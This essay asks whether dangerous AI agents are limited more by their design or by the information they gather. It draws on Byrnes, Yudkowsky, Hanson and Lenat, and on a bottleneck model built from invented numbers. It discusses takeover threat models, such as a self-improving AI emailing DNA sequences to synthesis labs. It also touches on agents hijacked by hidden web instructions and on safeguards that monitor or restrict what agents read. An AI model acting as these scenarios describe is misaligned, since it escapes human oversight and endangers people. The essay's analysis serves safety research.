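# Are dangerous AI agents limited by their design or by the information they gather?

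## What an agent starts with and what it learns later

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It plans, acts, looks at the result and decides what to do next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists creating files, acting on the web and handing tasks to other agents as typical actions. Most present-day agents run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The agenda also reports that some developers can no longer rule out a high risk that people will misuse their models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

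An agent's power to do harm on that scale comes partly from what it starts with and partly from what it learns while it works. Threat models, accounts of how a system could come to cause harm, differ on which of the two limits dangerous agents.

The disagreement affects how useful it is to control what an agent reads. If design is the limit, a well enough designed agent needs very little information from the world, perhaps a handful of observations, and restricting its reading achieves little because it can work out whatever is withheld. If information is the limit, even a brilliant agent has to obtain specifics, such as the layout of a particular network or the details of a laboratory procedure, and obtaining them leaves traces. The people running the agent can then restrict what reaches it, log what it reads, and have some chance of noticing trouble early.

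### Four layers

It helps to split an agent into four layers, because different people and processes write each of them.

**Design** is the learning algorithm and network structure that people write before the system has learned from any data. It can be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small GPT, the kind of network behind most chatbots. Karpathy writes, "Everything else is just efficiency." The toy model has 4,192 weights, according to *microgpt demystifying llms*, a walkthrough of the script, while large models have hundreds of billions. Efficiency at that scale takes a great deal of engineering, so every laboratory's real code is longer than 200 lines, but the core recipe is about that size and contains no knowledge of chemistry, French or computer networks.

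**Weights** are the numbers inside the network. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's output fits the training data, and they hold most of a model's knowledge at release. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that weights mix facts, procedures and rules of conduct so thoroughly that correcting one fact, such as the name of a country's head of state, takes retraining or a delicate edit that may damage something else. Auditors also can't get a list of the model's knowledge by inspecting the weights.

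The **scaffold** is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, runs it in a loop and manages its notes. Many researchers call it a harness. *SIA* (2026) uses the two words interchangeably for every fixed part of an agent other than its weights, including the standing instructions that precede each request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats harness and scaffold as separate parts, and treats the loop as what makes something an agent, so a model that answers once and stops is not one.

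The scaffold around a model can greatly affect an agent's performance. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) cites reports that changing the scaffold around the same model can alter results on one benchmark as much as sixfold. In the paper's own experiment, over 54 games, a planning layer written in ordinary code raised an agent's win rate by 24.1 percentage points. The layer made no calls to the language model. Hand-written planning probably works better in games than in messier work, so the gain may not carry over.

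Programmers have traditionally written scaffolds by hand. That is changing: the system in *SIA* updates both its own scaffold and its own weights.

**Acquired information** is whatever the agent learns during deployment, when it is working inside or outside the company that made it. Almost anyone can add to this information. Its sources include a colleague's email, a stranger's web page, an error message and the agent's own earlier notes. Information intake is slightly broader because it includes everything that reaches the agent and that it could learn from, whether or not it does.

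### Why "code or information" is ambiguous

In older software, design and information are fairly easy to tell apart. Programmers write the code, such as a spreadsheet program, and the code reads data, such as the figures in a spreadsheet. The distinction is less clear for language models. Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) describes a network's weights as program code that no human writes. It treats the dataset and the network's rough structure as the real source code. Training then "compiles" the dataset into a finished program, much as a compiler turns a programmer's text into something a machine can run.

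A model's knowledge of chemistry can reasonably be classed as either code or information, because it is part of the program that the company ships and it came from textbooks. The Singapore Consensus also combines the two in its glossary, which defines an AI model as a computer program, "often automatically created by learning from data".

It is useful to distinguish what an agent starts with from what it learns later by when the information arrives and where it comes from. An agent starts with everything in its weights when deployment begins, even though that came from data. Information that arrives afterwards is acquired, wherever it is stored, including in the weights if someone later updates them on it. "Code", as one side of the question, means only the agent's design.

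Unless they distinguish what an agent starts with from what it learns later, two people can agree that knowledge is the limit but want different safeguards. One may have textbook knowledge in mind and want pretraining data filtering, which removes chosen material from the data before a model first trains on it. The other may want to monitor what the agent looks up during a task. If the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights, this monitoring won't detect it, because the agent doesn't need to look it up.

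### Words for learning

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one person learns to make an omelette in three attempts and another takes thirty, the first is more sample-efficient. Some of that gap may come from the learner's prior, which is what a learner assumes or favours before seeing the evidence at hand. Someone who has fried eggs for years already knows most of what making an omelette requires.

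A model's context window is the amount of text and other input it can take into account at one time. In-context learning is getting better at a task from material in that window, with the weights unchanged. For example, a model shown three properly completed expense forms will often complete a fourth in the same style. Unless something saves this improvement, a new session starts without it, which Zhou and colleagues call "partial amnesia".

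The usual remedy is a memory bank, a store of notes or records that an agent writes to and reads from across sessions. Zhou and colleagues compare such aids to a shopping list, which lets a shopper do the easier task of recognising written items instead of recalling what the kitchen lacks, without enlarging the shopper's memory.

Continual learning means lasting updates to an agent during deployment, whether to its weights, notes, scaffold or tools. People also call it online learning when the updates come soon after the experience that prompted them. For example, a receptionist who finds out on the job which couriers need a signature has learned continually, whether they memorize this or write it on a card.

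A system can react to its surroundings without learning from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which responds to every change in temperature but may always follow the same rule. A language model's answers likewise vary with its input, and that variation alone doesn't show that the model has retained anything.

### One office task, layer by layer

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, imagine an office assistant that faces three requests: rewrite a meeting note, find the current return policy of a supplier that often changes its documents, and decide whether to act on a customer's account. To rewrite the note, the agent needs little beyond what is already in its weights. The supplier request is more instructive. In a longer version of it, a manager asks the agent to return forty faulty keyboards.

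The scaffold first places the request in the context window, together with the date, a list of tools and a memory-bank note that reads "this supplier wants photographs". The agent wrote that note after an earlier return, so its content is acquired information, though the scaffold fetched it.

To understand the request, the model uses knowledge in its weights, such as English, the idea of a return, and the fact that suppliers set deadlines. The weights may even contain this supplier's policy as it stood when the training data ended, say thirty days. That figure is unreliable because the policy may have changed since then. Abbas and colleagues say that facts which change often should be stored outside the weights, where the system can retrieve a fresh copy. The agent therefore opens a browser, which the scaffold provides, and finds that the limit is now fourteen days. The order record shows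 that the keyboards arrived eleven days ago. Both figures are acquired information, but the skill of working out that three days remain comes from the weights.

The agent drafts a polite email, again relying on its weights, and the scaffold determines whether it can send the email itself or must wait for the manager's approval. Finally, the agent adds "return window now 14 days" to its notes. This is a simple form of continual learning, and it is easy to reverse because anyone can correct or delete the line without retraining the model.

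The agent's design determined how well training could turn text into skill, and it governs how the network combines a sentence on a web page with a date in an order record. The design supplied none of the facts used in the job. A better design might have produced the same competence from far less text.

The layers also depend on one another. Without the supplier's page, the agent may write a confident email based on terms that expired last year. A much weaker model may still miscount the days with the page open.

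### What "bottleneck" means

The bottleneck is the factor whose improvement, while the others stay fixed, would raise an agent's dangerous capability most. In symbols, let P(m, k) be the chance that an agent with model m and acquired information k succeeds at some harmful task. Let m′ be a better model and k′ better information. Then compare

P(m′, k) − P(m, k) with P(m, k′) − P(m, k).

If the first difference is larger, the model is the bottleneck for that agent and task, and if the second is larger, information is. The comparison requires stating the size of each improvement, which people often fail to do. A newer model and a stolen document have no common unit, so a claim about bottlenecks means little unless we know which model and which document are being compared.

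The following numbers are invented. They give the chance of success at one harmful task.

| | Without the key information | With the key information |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 10% |
| Strong model | 15% | 80% |

With the weaker model and no information, the agent succeeds 5% of the time (the top left corner of the table). The information alone adds 5 points, and the stronger model alone adds 10. If the two gains added up, the stronger model with the information would succeed 20% of the time. If they multiplied, with the information doubling the chance and the stronger model tripling it, it would succeed 30% of the time. The table shows 80%, so most of the danger comes from combining the two.

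Whether the model or the information limits an agent more depends on what the agent already has. For the weak model without the information, the model is the slightly greater limit, since improving it adds 10 points and supplying the information adds 5. For the strong model without the information, the limit is the information, which adds 65 points. For the weak model that already has the information, the limit is the model, and improving it adds 70 points. Averaging over the two orders in which the improvements might arrive credits the model with 40 of the 75 points and the information with 35, but no agent in the table gains 40 points from a better model; it gains either 10 or 70. People could disagree about which matters more because they are picturing different cells of the table.

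In the table, withholding the information cuts the strong model's success rate from 80% to 15%, and the weak model's from 10% to 5%. This safeguard therefore goes from nearly pointless to very valuable as models improve, provided that the strong model cannot work out the missing information by itself. Much of the dispute between the rival views is about whether it can.

Real agents show this kind of dependence between weights and scaffold. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), a model trained under one scaffold did worse under a new one while its weights were frozen. After further training with the same budget under each scaffold, the new scaffold produced the best agent, although a test with frozen weights would have rejected that scaffold.

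The bottleneck can also change as one factor improves. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes but does not test that an agent needs a minimum scaffold to work at all, that a few simple tools then raise its success rate quickly, and that further additions help little. If this is right, the scaffold is the bottleneck for a bare model but stops being one after a few simple tools are added.

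### Ability and inclination

The table gives the agent's chance of success if it tries, but doesn't show whether it would try. The *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction. It lists capabilities, such as offensive hacking and adaptively learning new tasks, separately from propensities, which are a model's "inclinations or tendencies". It lists affordances, such as access to tools and computing power, under another heading.

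Testers have to design tests carefully to separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a model a task that it can finish with either a safe tool or a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, then puts the model under pressure. Because the model can use either tool, its choice reflects inclination. Ordinary tests mix ability and inclination. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that measuring propensities alongside capabilities predicted models' performance better than measuring capabilities alone. A poor score on a dangerous task may therefore come from reluctance as well as inability.

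The chance of harm in a given task is roughly the chance that the agent attempts it times the chance that the attempt succeeds. The bottleneck question is about the chance of success. An agent with the table's 80% chance of success that tries once in a thousand tasks would succeed in 8 tasks out of 10,000. All the layers can affect both chances. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using standing instructions to shift a model's level of a given tendency along a scale from −3 to +3, so a paragraph of text in the scaffold can change what an agent is inclined to do. A web page may contain a missing technical detail, which makes success likelier, or a hidden instruction that hijacks the agent, which makes an attempt likelier.

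## The case that design is the bottleneck

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Steven Byrnes, who studies brains to make brain-like AI safe, think the learning algorithm matters most. On their view, a good enough learner will get the knowledge it needs by reading, experimenting and thinking, fast enough that what it knew at the start hardly matters. Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" presents the most extreme version, in which minds infer a great deal from very little evidence. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued against Yudkowsky on this, thinks intelligence is mostly accumulated content.

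Yudkowsky and Byrnes both think an agent needs information. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, pictures an advanced AI as a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who have never come across cryptocurrency. At first they may not be able to answer a question about it. But after a day of reading and trying out code, which for them is months or years of thought, they know more about it than any human expert. Byrnes's point is that they can figure out what they don't know.

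This complicates the definition of a bottleneck, which holds the acquired information k fixed while the model m improves. Byrnes expects k to rise with m, because a better learner finds more out. If k(m) is the information that model m gathers when left alone, the gain he has in mind is

P(m′, k(m′)) − P(m, k(m)),

which can be large even where P(m′, k) − P(m, k) is small. So someone could accept every number from an experiment that held information fixed and still agree with Byrnes. Evidence that better learners don't gather much more, or can't gather it without someone noticing, would count against him.

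### From the brain to a "simple(ish) core"

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. He thinks it runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout, which starts out random and picks up its content from experience. If so, vision, language and planning don't each need their own learning method.

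He expects some readers to reject this, so he has a fallback that needs only the brain as a whole. Whatever the brain's algorithm is, its description has to fit in the genome, and the genome is small. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees either. Yet this one brain design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. (Farming is the weakest item on the list, since foragers had long burned land and encouraged useful plants. Rockets are harder to explain away.)

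Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", an algorithm that can learn almost anything and that nobody has found yet. He thinks language models lack it, and that companies compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

Byrnes expects an AI to learn a new line of work, such as industrial design, without anyone doing research to adapt it. Many economists would expect engineers to do a lot of that research, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it. Humans already learn new work without being redesigned. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and those who want to do industrial design just learn it. Likewise, a person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours, with the same brain design as before.

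### How small is the genome?

Byrnes gives no figure, but it is easy to work out. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes.

People carry two nearly identical copies of the genome. Much of the sequence probably does nothing. By one common estimate, natural selection preserves about 8% of it, or about 60 megabytes. Chimpanzee and human genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. A compressed list of those differences would take around 40 megabytes, though most of them probably have no effect.

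| | Approximate size in megabytes |
|---|---|
| Human genome | 775 |
| Part that natural selection preserves | 60 |
| Single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees | 40 |
| Language model with 500 billion weights, at one byte each | 500,000 |
| The brain's 100 trillion synapses, at one bit each | 12,500,000 |

The genome has one bit for every 16,000 synapses, the connections between brain cells, so it can't list them individually. It has to encode general rules, and the detail, including knowledge of subjects like linear algebra, has to come from growth and experience. A compact design can produce a general learner, so that part of the argument holds up.

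The genome is small compared with the finished brain, but 60 megabytes is large for a program. At forty characters a line, it comes to 1.5 million lines of code, while Karpathy's toy GPT has 200. A design of that size could be one elegant idea or thousands of separate tricks that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to collect, and we can't tell which from the file size.

A short design can still be hard to find. One commenter on Byrnes's post notes that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but that the field needed many years of research to work it out.

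The genome's small size limits how much information the design can contain, but not how much the learner needs from outside. A child born with all 775 megabytes still needs about twenty years of experience, much of it teaching, to become an engineer.

### One gaming card and thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI running at human speed would need about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a high-end home computer. He thinks the same chip would be enough to train it from scratch.

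Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) estimates how much computation the brain does. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. Byrnes counts one arithmetic operation per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations a second. An Nvidia RTX 4090, his example of a gaming card, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second.

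Byrnes thinks the real requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because running the brain's algorithm directly should take far less computation than simulating its cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. Byrnes admits he doesn't justify the factor of 100. He put the chance that one such card could run a human-level AI at 75%.

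He again uses people to estimate the computation needed for training. Raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this ratio with an estimate of several hundred million for AI, apparently extrapolated from language models. If the human ratio applied to AI, anyone with the hardware to run such an AI could also train one.

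In 2025 Byrnes estimated that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²², would take a single 4090 graphics card more than seven years. Byrnes says "many months" for one card, so he must be counting on some of the extra efficiency. But he expects researchers to use about ten H100 data-centre chips, which could finish in about three weeks.

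He acknowledges that all this is rough, and lists several ways the hardware estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with more computing power. In 2023 he thought that an adult brain stores less than about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this to 100 in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 books, but he kept his conclusion.

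Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

His reason is that for a system that learns from scratch, most of the work comes before it does anything impressive. A language model does useful things early because it imitates people who can already do them. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, had no such help. By his account, it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get it far beyond that. In July 2026 he added that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes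 largely from their dependence on data and computing power, and so wouldn't recur in a brain-like system.

The commenter disagrees and has the stronger argument. Chess and Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill, and people got them quite far with imitation and hand-written rules. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero takes 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. A weaker and more expensive version of any new approach will probably come first, and developers will have strong reasons to combine it with their existing language models.

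Byrnes replies to this kind of argument by asking what would hold progress back, and he can't think of anything. The commenter answers that the first version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times the computation of a human brain, and that closing that gap takes time. On this account, someone with a much bigger cluster would have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

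### Language models and the Riemann hypothesis

In June 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever developers added to their training or scaffolding. For example, he thought they would never take a company from business plan to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He didn't argue for this view in the post, but he allowed that he could be wrong and expected to find out quite soon.

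Byrnes argued that a simple and powerful algorithm could exist even though nobody had found it. Good ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, he said, and he gave wheels on suitcases as an example. He also brought up the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Nobody had solved it despite a $1 million prize, but he argued that the proof didn't have to be complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

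On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had solved a famous mathematical problem. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. That version passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

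The Riemann hypothesis now looks like a poor example of a problem waiting for someone to find a simple idea, though a short proof may still turn up. The result also counts against some of what Byrnes said about language models. He held that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which makes existing human knowledge a natural ceiling. This proof is above that ceiling because no human had it. He also expected language models to remain research tools in the same class as Google or a programming environment. But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is not something a search engine contributes.

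But Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting. Mathematics is also unusual in that a machine can check every step. The proof is so only weak evidence about whether a language model could found and run a company, where nobody can check each decision as it is made.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky (2013) had already drawn a similar lesson from human evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. If a bigger ape brain were enough, he argues, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because selection can easily change the size of an organ. The gain in ability also didn't need a hundredfold increase in hardware, so large gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more computing power.

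Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and leave more energy for, say, the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. Yudkowsky concedes that we can learn very little from this about how large the returns were.

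He adds that if each step towards intelligence were much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the world because its poison is the best, but humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence. Evolution produced this lead blindly, in a few hundred thousand generations. Researchers can change a design on purpose, and an AI could eventually redesign itself.

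In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that has improved itself solves the problem of predicting protein structures, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make the proteins to order. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem for single proteins in 2020, without general intelligence. Its design was much better than that of earlier programs, but it also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades.

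### Was it brains or culture?

One objection is that a lone human isn't very impressive. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can tell each other what they learn. The Moon landing drew on what millions of people had found out over centuries, so it is a poor measure of what one brain can do.

Hanson's version of this objection depends on a threshold. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its architecture. Modest improvements can have huge effects if they allow a species that was losing its know-how to start accumulating it. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* illustrates this with notation from epidemiology, where R is the number of people to whom each holder of a skill passes it on. After ten generations,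 the number of people with the skill falls to 35% of its original level if R is 0.9, but grows to 2.6 times that level if R is 1.1.

Past the threshold, knowledge can grow while brains stay the same. Farming and industry needed no new kind of brain, yet in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson observed that each seems to have sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans did.

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains why the change would have been so abrupt. People learn within a lifetime far faster than evolution changes their genes. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.3 billion in the twenty years that evolution takes for one generation. Before culture, death wiped out nearly all of that learning. Culture let some of it pass to the next generation, a gain that a species can make only once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans,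 and AI*, thinks that going from no conceptual understanding to some is also a one-time step, just as we can work out the basics of biology only once.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has gathered evidence for the importance of culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note in *The cultural niche* (2011) that in the last 60,000 years humans have come to occupy a wider range than any other land species. Henrich's cases of stranded explorers are evidence against the usual explanation, that people are clever enough to work out how to live anywhere.

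In 1846 the Arctic ice trapped John Franklin's two ships near King William Island. The 129 men had nearly two years to work out how to live there, and all of them died, in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo themselves, but apparently not how to destroy an enzyme in it that breaks down vitamin B1. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

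These men had ordinary human brains and every reason to use them, but they couldn't reinvent what local children grew up learning. Starvation would have made it harder for them to work things out. They are also a poor model for an AI that can read, because an agent with a library and a search engine is more like King, who lived among the Yandruwandha, than like Burke and Wills on their own. The cases show that information is vital, but not that such an agent would struggle to get it.

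A more controlled comparison tests children before they have absorbed much culture. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or grasping what someone was trying to do. These were the average shares of correct responses:

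| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees at dealing with objects but much better at dealing with people. This is what we would expect if humans' main strength is learning from each other. But the toddlers' brains still had years to grow, whereas many of the apes were adults, so equal scores at that age don't imply equal potential. The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks.

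Yudkowsky's answer is that only one species had a brain that could build such a culture. He argued in a 2013 report that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could send skills directly from one brain to another. An attempt to give a chimpanzee human culture lends his view some support. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Over nine months Gua did well at many everyday tasks but never learned to speak. Being good at copying others, the skill that set the children apart, also depends partly on how a brain is built.

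So the history looks much like the earlier table of invented numbers. A chimpanzee gets little out of human culture, and a human may starve without the right culture. People needed both the brain and the culture to reach the Moon, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

People still disagree about whether more thresholds lie ahead. If humans owe their lead to crossing one, a better design needn't bring another jump of the same size. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a thousand beings who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo 100 million who pass on nothing, but a thousand who pass on everything might not outdo 100 million who pass on 1%. He accepts that such thresholds exist, but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important ones.

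A trained AI system can be copied exactly, and the copies might be able to pool what they learn. People who credit culture for human success also have reason to worry about this, because AI systems could be much better than humans at sharing knowledge.

### The threat that follows

Byrnes thinks the dangerous system will arrive with little warning. He expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within about two years, and doesn't rule out this happening in a single training run. Until then it would be an obscure research topic, less useful than the language models of the day.

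The builders would probably be a small group. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to use it, and ten chips are easy to hide. Watching the handful of companies with giant data centres would therefore do little good.

He also expects little or no deployment beforehand, even inside the organisation that builds the system. Training would be so cheap that the developers would have little need for early revenue, and their engineers would get more out of improving the system than releasing it. Nobody would have years of logs or a series of smaller incidents to learn from. Laboratory tests might also mislead, since a system that keeps learning can fail a test and later work out what it was missing.

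A safeguard that monitors what deployed agents read would therefore come too late. Restricting information could still help in the laboratory. The von Neumann copies needed a day with the literature to master cryptocurrency, and a developer who keeps a system off the internet chooses what it reads. Byrnes wants people to work out procedures for sealed test environments now, because he expects the approach to look harmless until shortly before it is dangerous.

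Most of this argument depends on training needing little compute and the remaining research taking little time. If the first versions need a large cluster, few organisations can build them, and outsiders can keep track of the clusters. If language models become dangerous agents before other designs do, those agents will be successors to products that people already use and monitor.

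## The case that knowledge is the bottleneck

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent years building programs that learn by discovery, and concluded that they learned slowly because they knew so little. In the 1980s he set out to write down the missing knowledge by hand. Hanson later used Lenat's conclusion to argue against Yudkowsky. A 2026 version of the argument is that much of the knowledge AI would need isn't written down anywhere. Byrnes, by contrast, expects a good enough learner to start out ignorant and catch up quickly.

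### AM and EURISKO

Lenat's first such program, AM, started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed its early success to a lucky match between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code. Because of this match, a small edit to the code often produced another sensible concept. When he tried the same kind of edit on the heuristics, the results were nearly always useless.

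Lenat's next program, EURISKO, used a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that small changes usually made sense. It worked on eight subjects, including number theory and chip design. It also designed fleets for Traveller, a space-combat game, and Lenat used them to win the American championship in 1981 and 1982. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. EURISKO could also rewrite the code that controlled it, but this always caused bugs.

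A better way of representing heuristics got EURISKO moving again, which suggests that its design had been holding it back. But by 1987, when he wrote *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* with Edward Feigenbaum, Lenat had decided that the program lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. It had run for several thousand hours, and he had expected computing time to be the limit. He compared it to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees.

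Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed that intelligence needs no sophisticated reasoning methods beyond those researchers have already found, which is nearly the opposite of Byrnes's idea of an undiscovered core. They also doubted that numbers could make up for missing knowledge. A million people couldn't cure cancer in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine what to try next. The same limit applies to a million copies of von Neumann. Lenat and Feigenbaum answered the objection that babies learn plenty while seeming to start with nothing by saying that evolution has already prepared babies' brains for many of the facts worth learning, and that babies still take years to learn them.

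Their best evidence came from Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, they counted how many structures remained as the program used more kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge in use | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Also how many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
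| Also rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Also first principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Also rules for interpreting NMR, a magnetic measurement | 1 |

A computer 43 million times as fast could have searched the whole list, but talking to chemists took far less effort. The last row mixes two kinds of knowledge, though. A programmer can supply the rules for reading an NMR result in advance because they are general, but the result itself has to come from the sample. An agent with the rules in its weights would still need someone to make the measurement.

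### A million facts by hand

Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that machine learning and language understanding were hard to scale up because the programs lacked substantial real-world knowledge. They planned for people to first enter broad common-sense knowledge by hand. The program would then know enough to learn faster by reading, and would do its own research once it reached the limits of human knowledge.

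The hand-coding came first because reading requires knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. His staff therefore entered facts too obvious to appear in books, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

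Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that fewer than a million entries would make a big difference, because that was about as much as people know. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky estimated 800,000, assuming that people form four lasting memories an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the job to take a decade, $50 million and 200 person-years.

By 1995 the staff had entered about a million facts and rules, and Lenat thought Cyc was nearly ready to learn by reading. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, four times the forecast cost and ten times the forecast labour. The project never produced the breakthrough Lenat expected. In 2023 he still argued for explicit knowledge, now to be used alongside language models. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy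 AI*, argued that these models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, while a system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning.

Cyc's failure is strong evidence against writing knowledge down by hand, but weaker evidence against the idea that knowing more makes learning faster. Language models fit that idea fairly well, since a model trained on a great deal of text can often pick up a new task from a few examples. But Lenat was wrong to think that a program couldn't learn much from reading until people had given it common sense, because language models got most of theirs from text.

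### Hanson's case against a sudden leap

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that its creator, Lenat, had since been wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that anyone so impressed by EURISKO should take seriously what Lenat learned from it, that "architecture is overrated". Architecture here means the general structure of a mind, as opposed to its knowledge of particular things.

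Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did, and Hanson disagreed. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, though Hanson thinks the shift proves little because contrarians usually win such votes.

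In his blog summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson says the dispute depends on how big the undiscovered insights about thinking in general are. For one small team to take over, each insight would have to make its AI much better at finding the next, until an AI that began by knowing almost nothing learns more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knows. Hanson expects superintelligent abilities to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and only a little from new architecture.

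He argued partly from economics. In studies of innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a single idea that improved all of it would be very unusual. Older AI researchers had also told him that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He thought recent successes, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, came more from cheap hardware and combining many small contributions than from new architecture.

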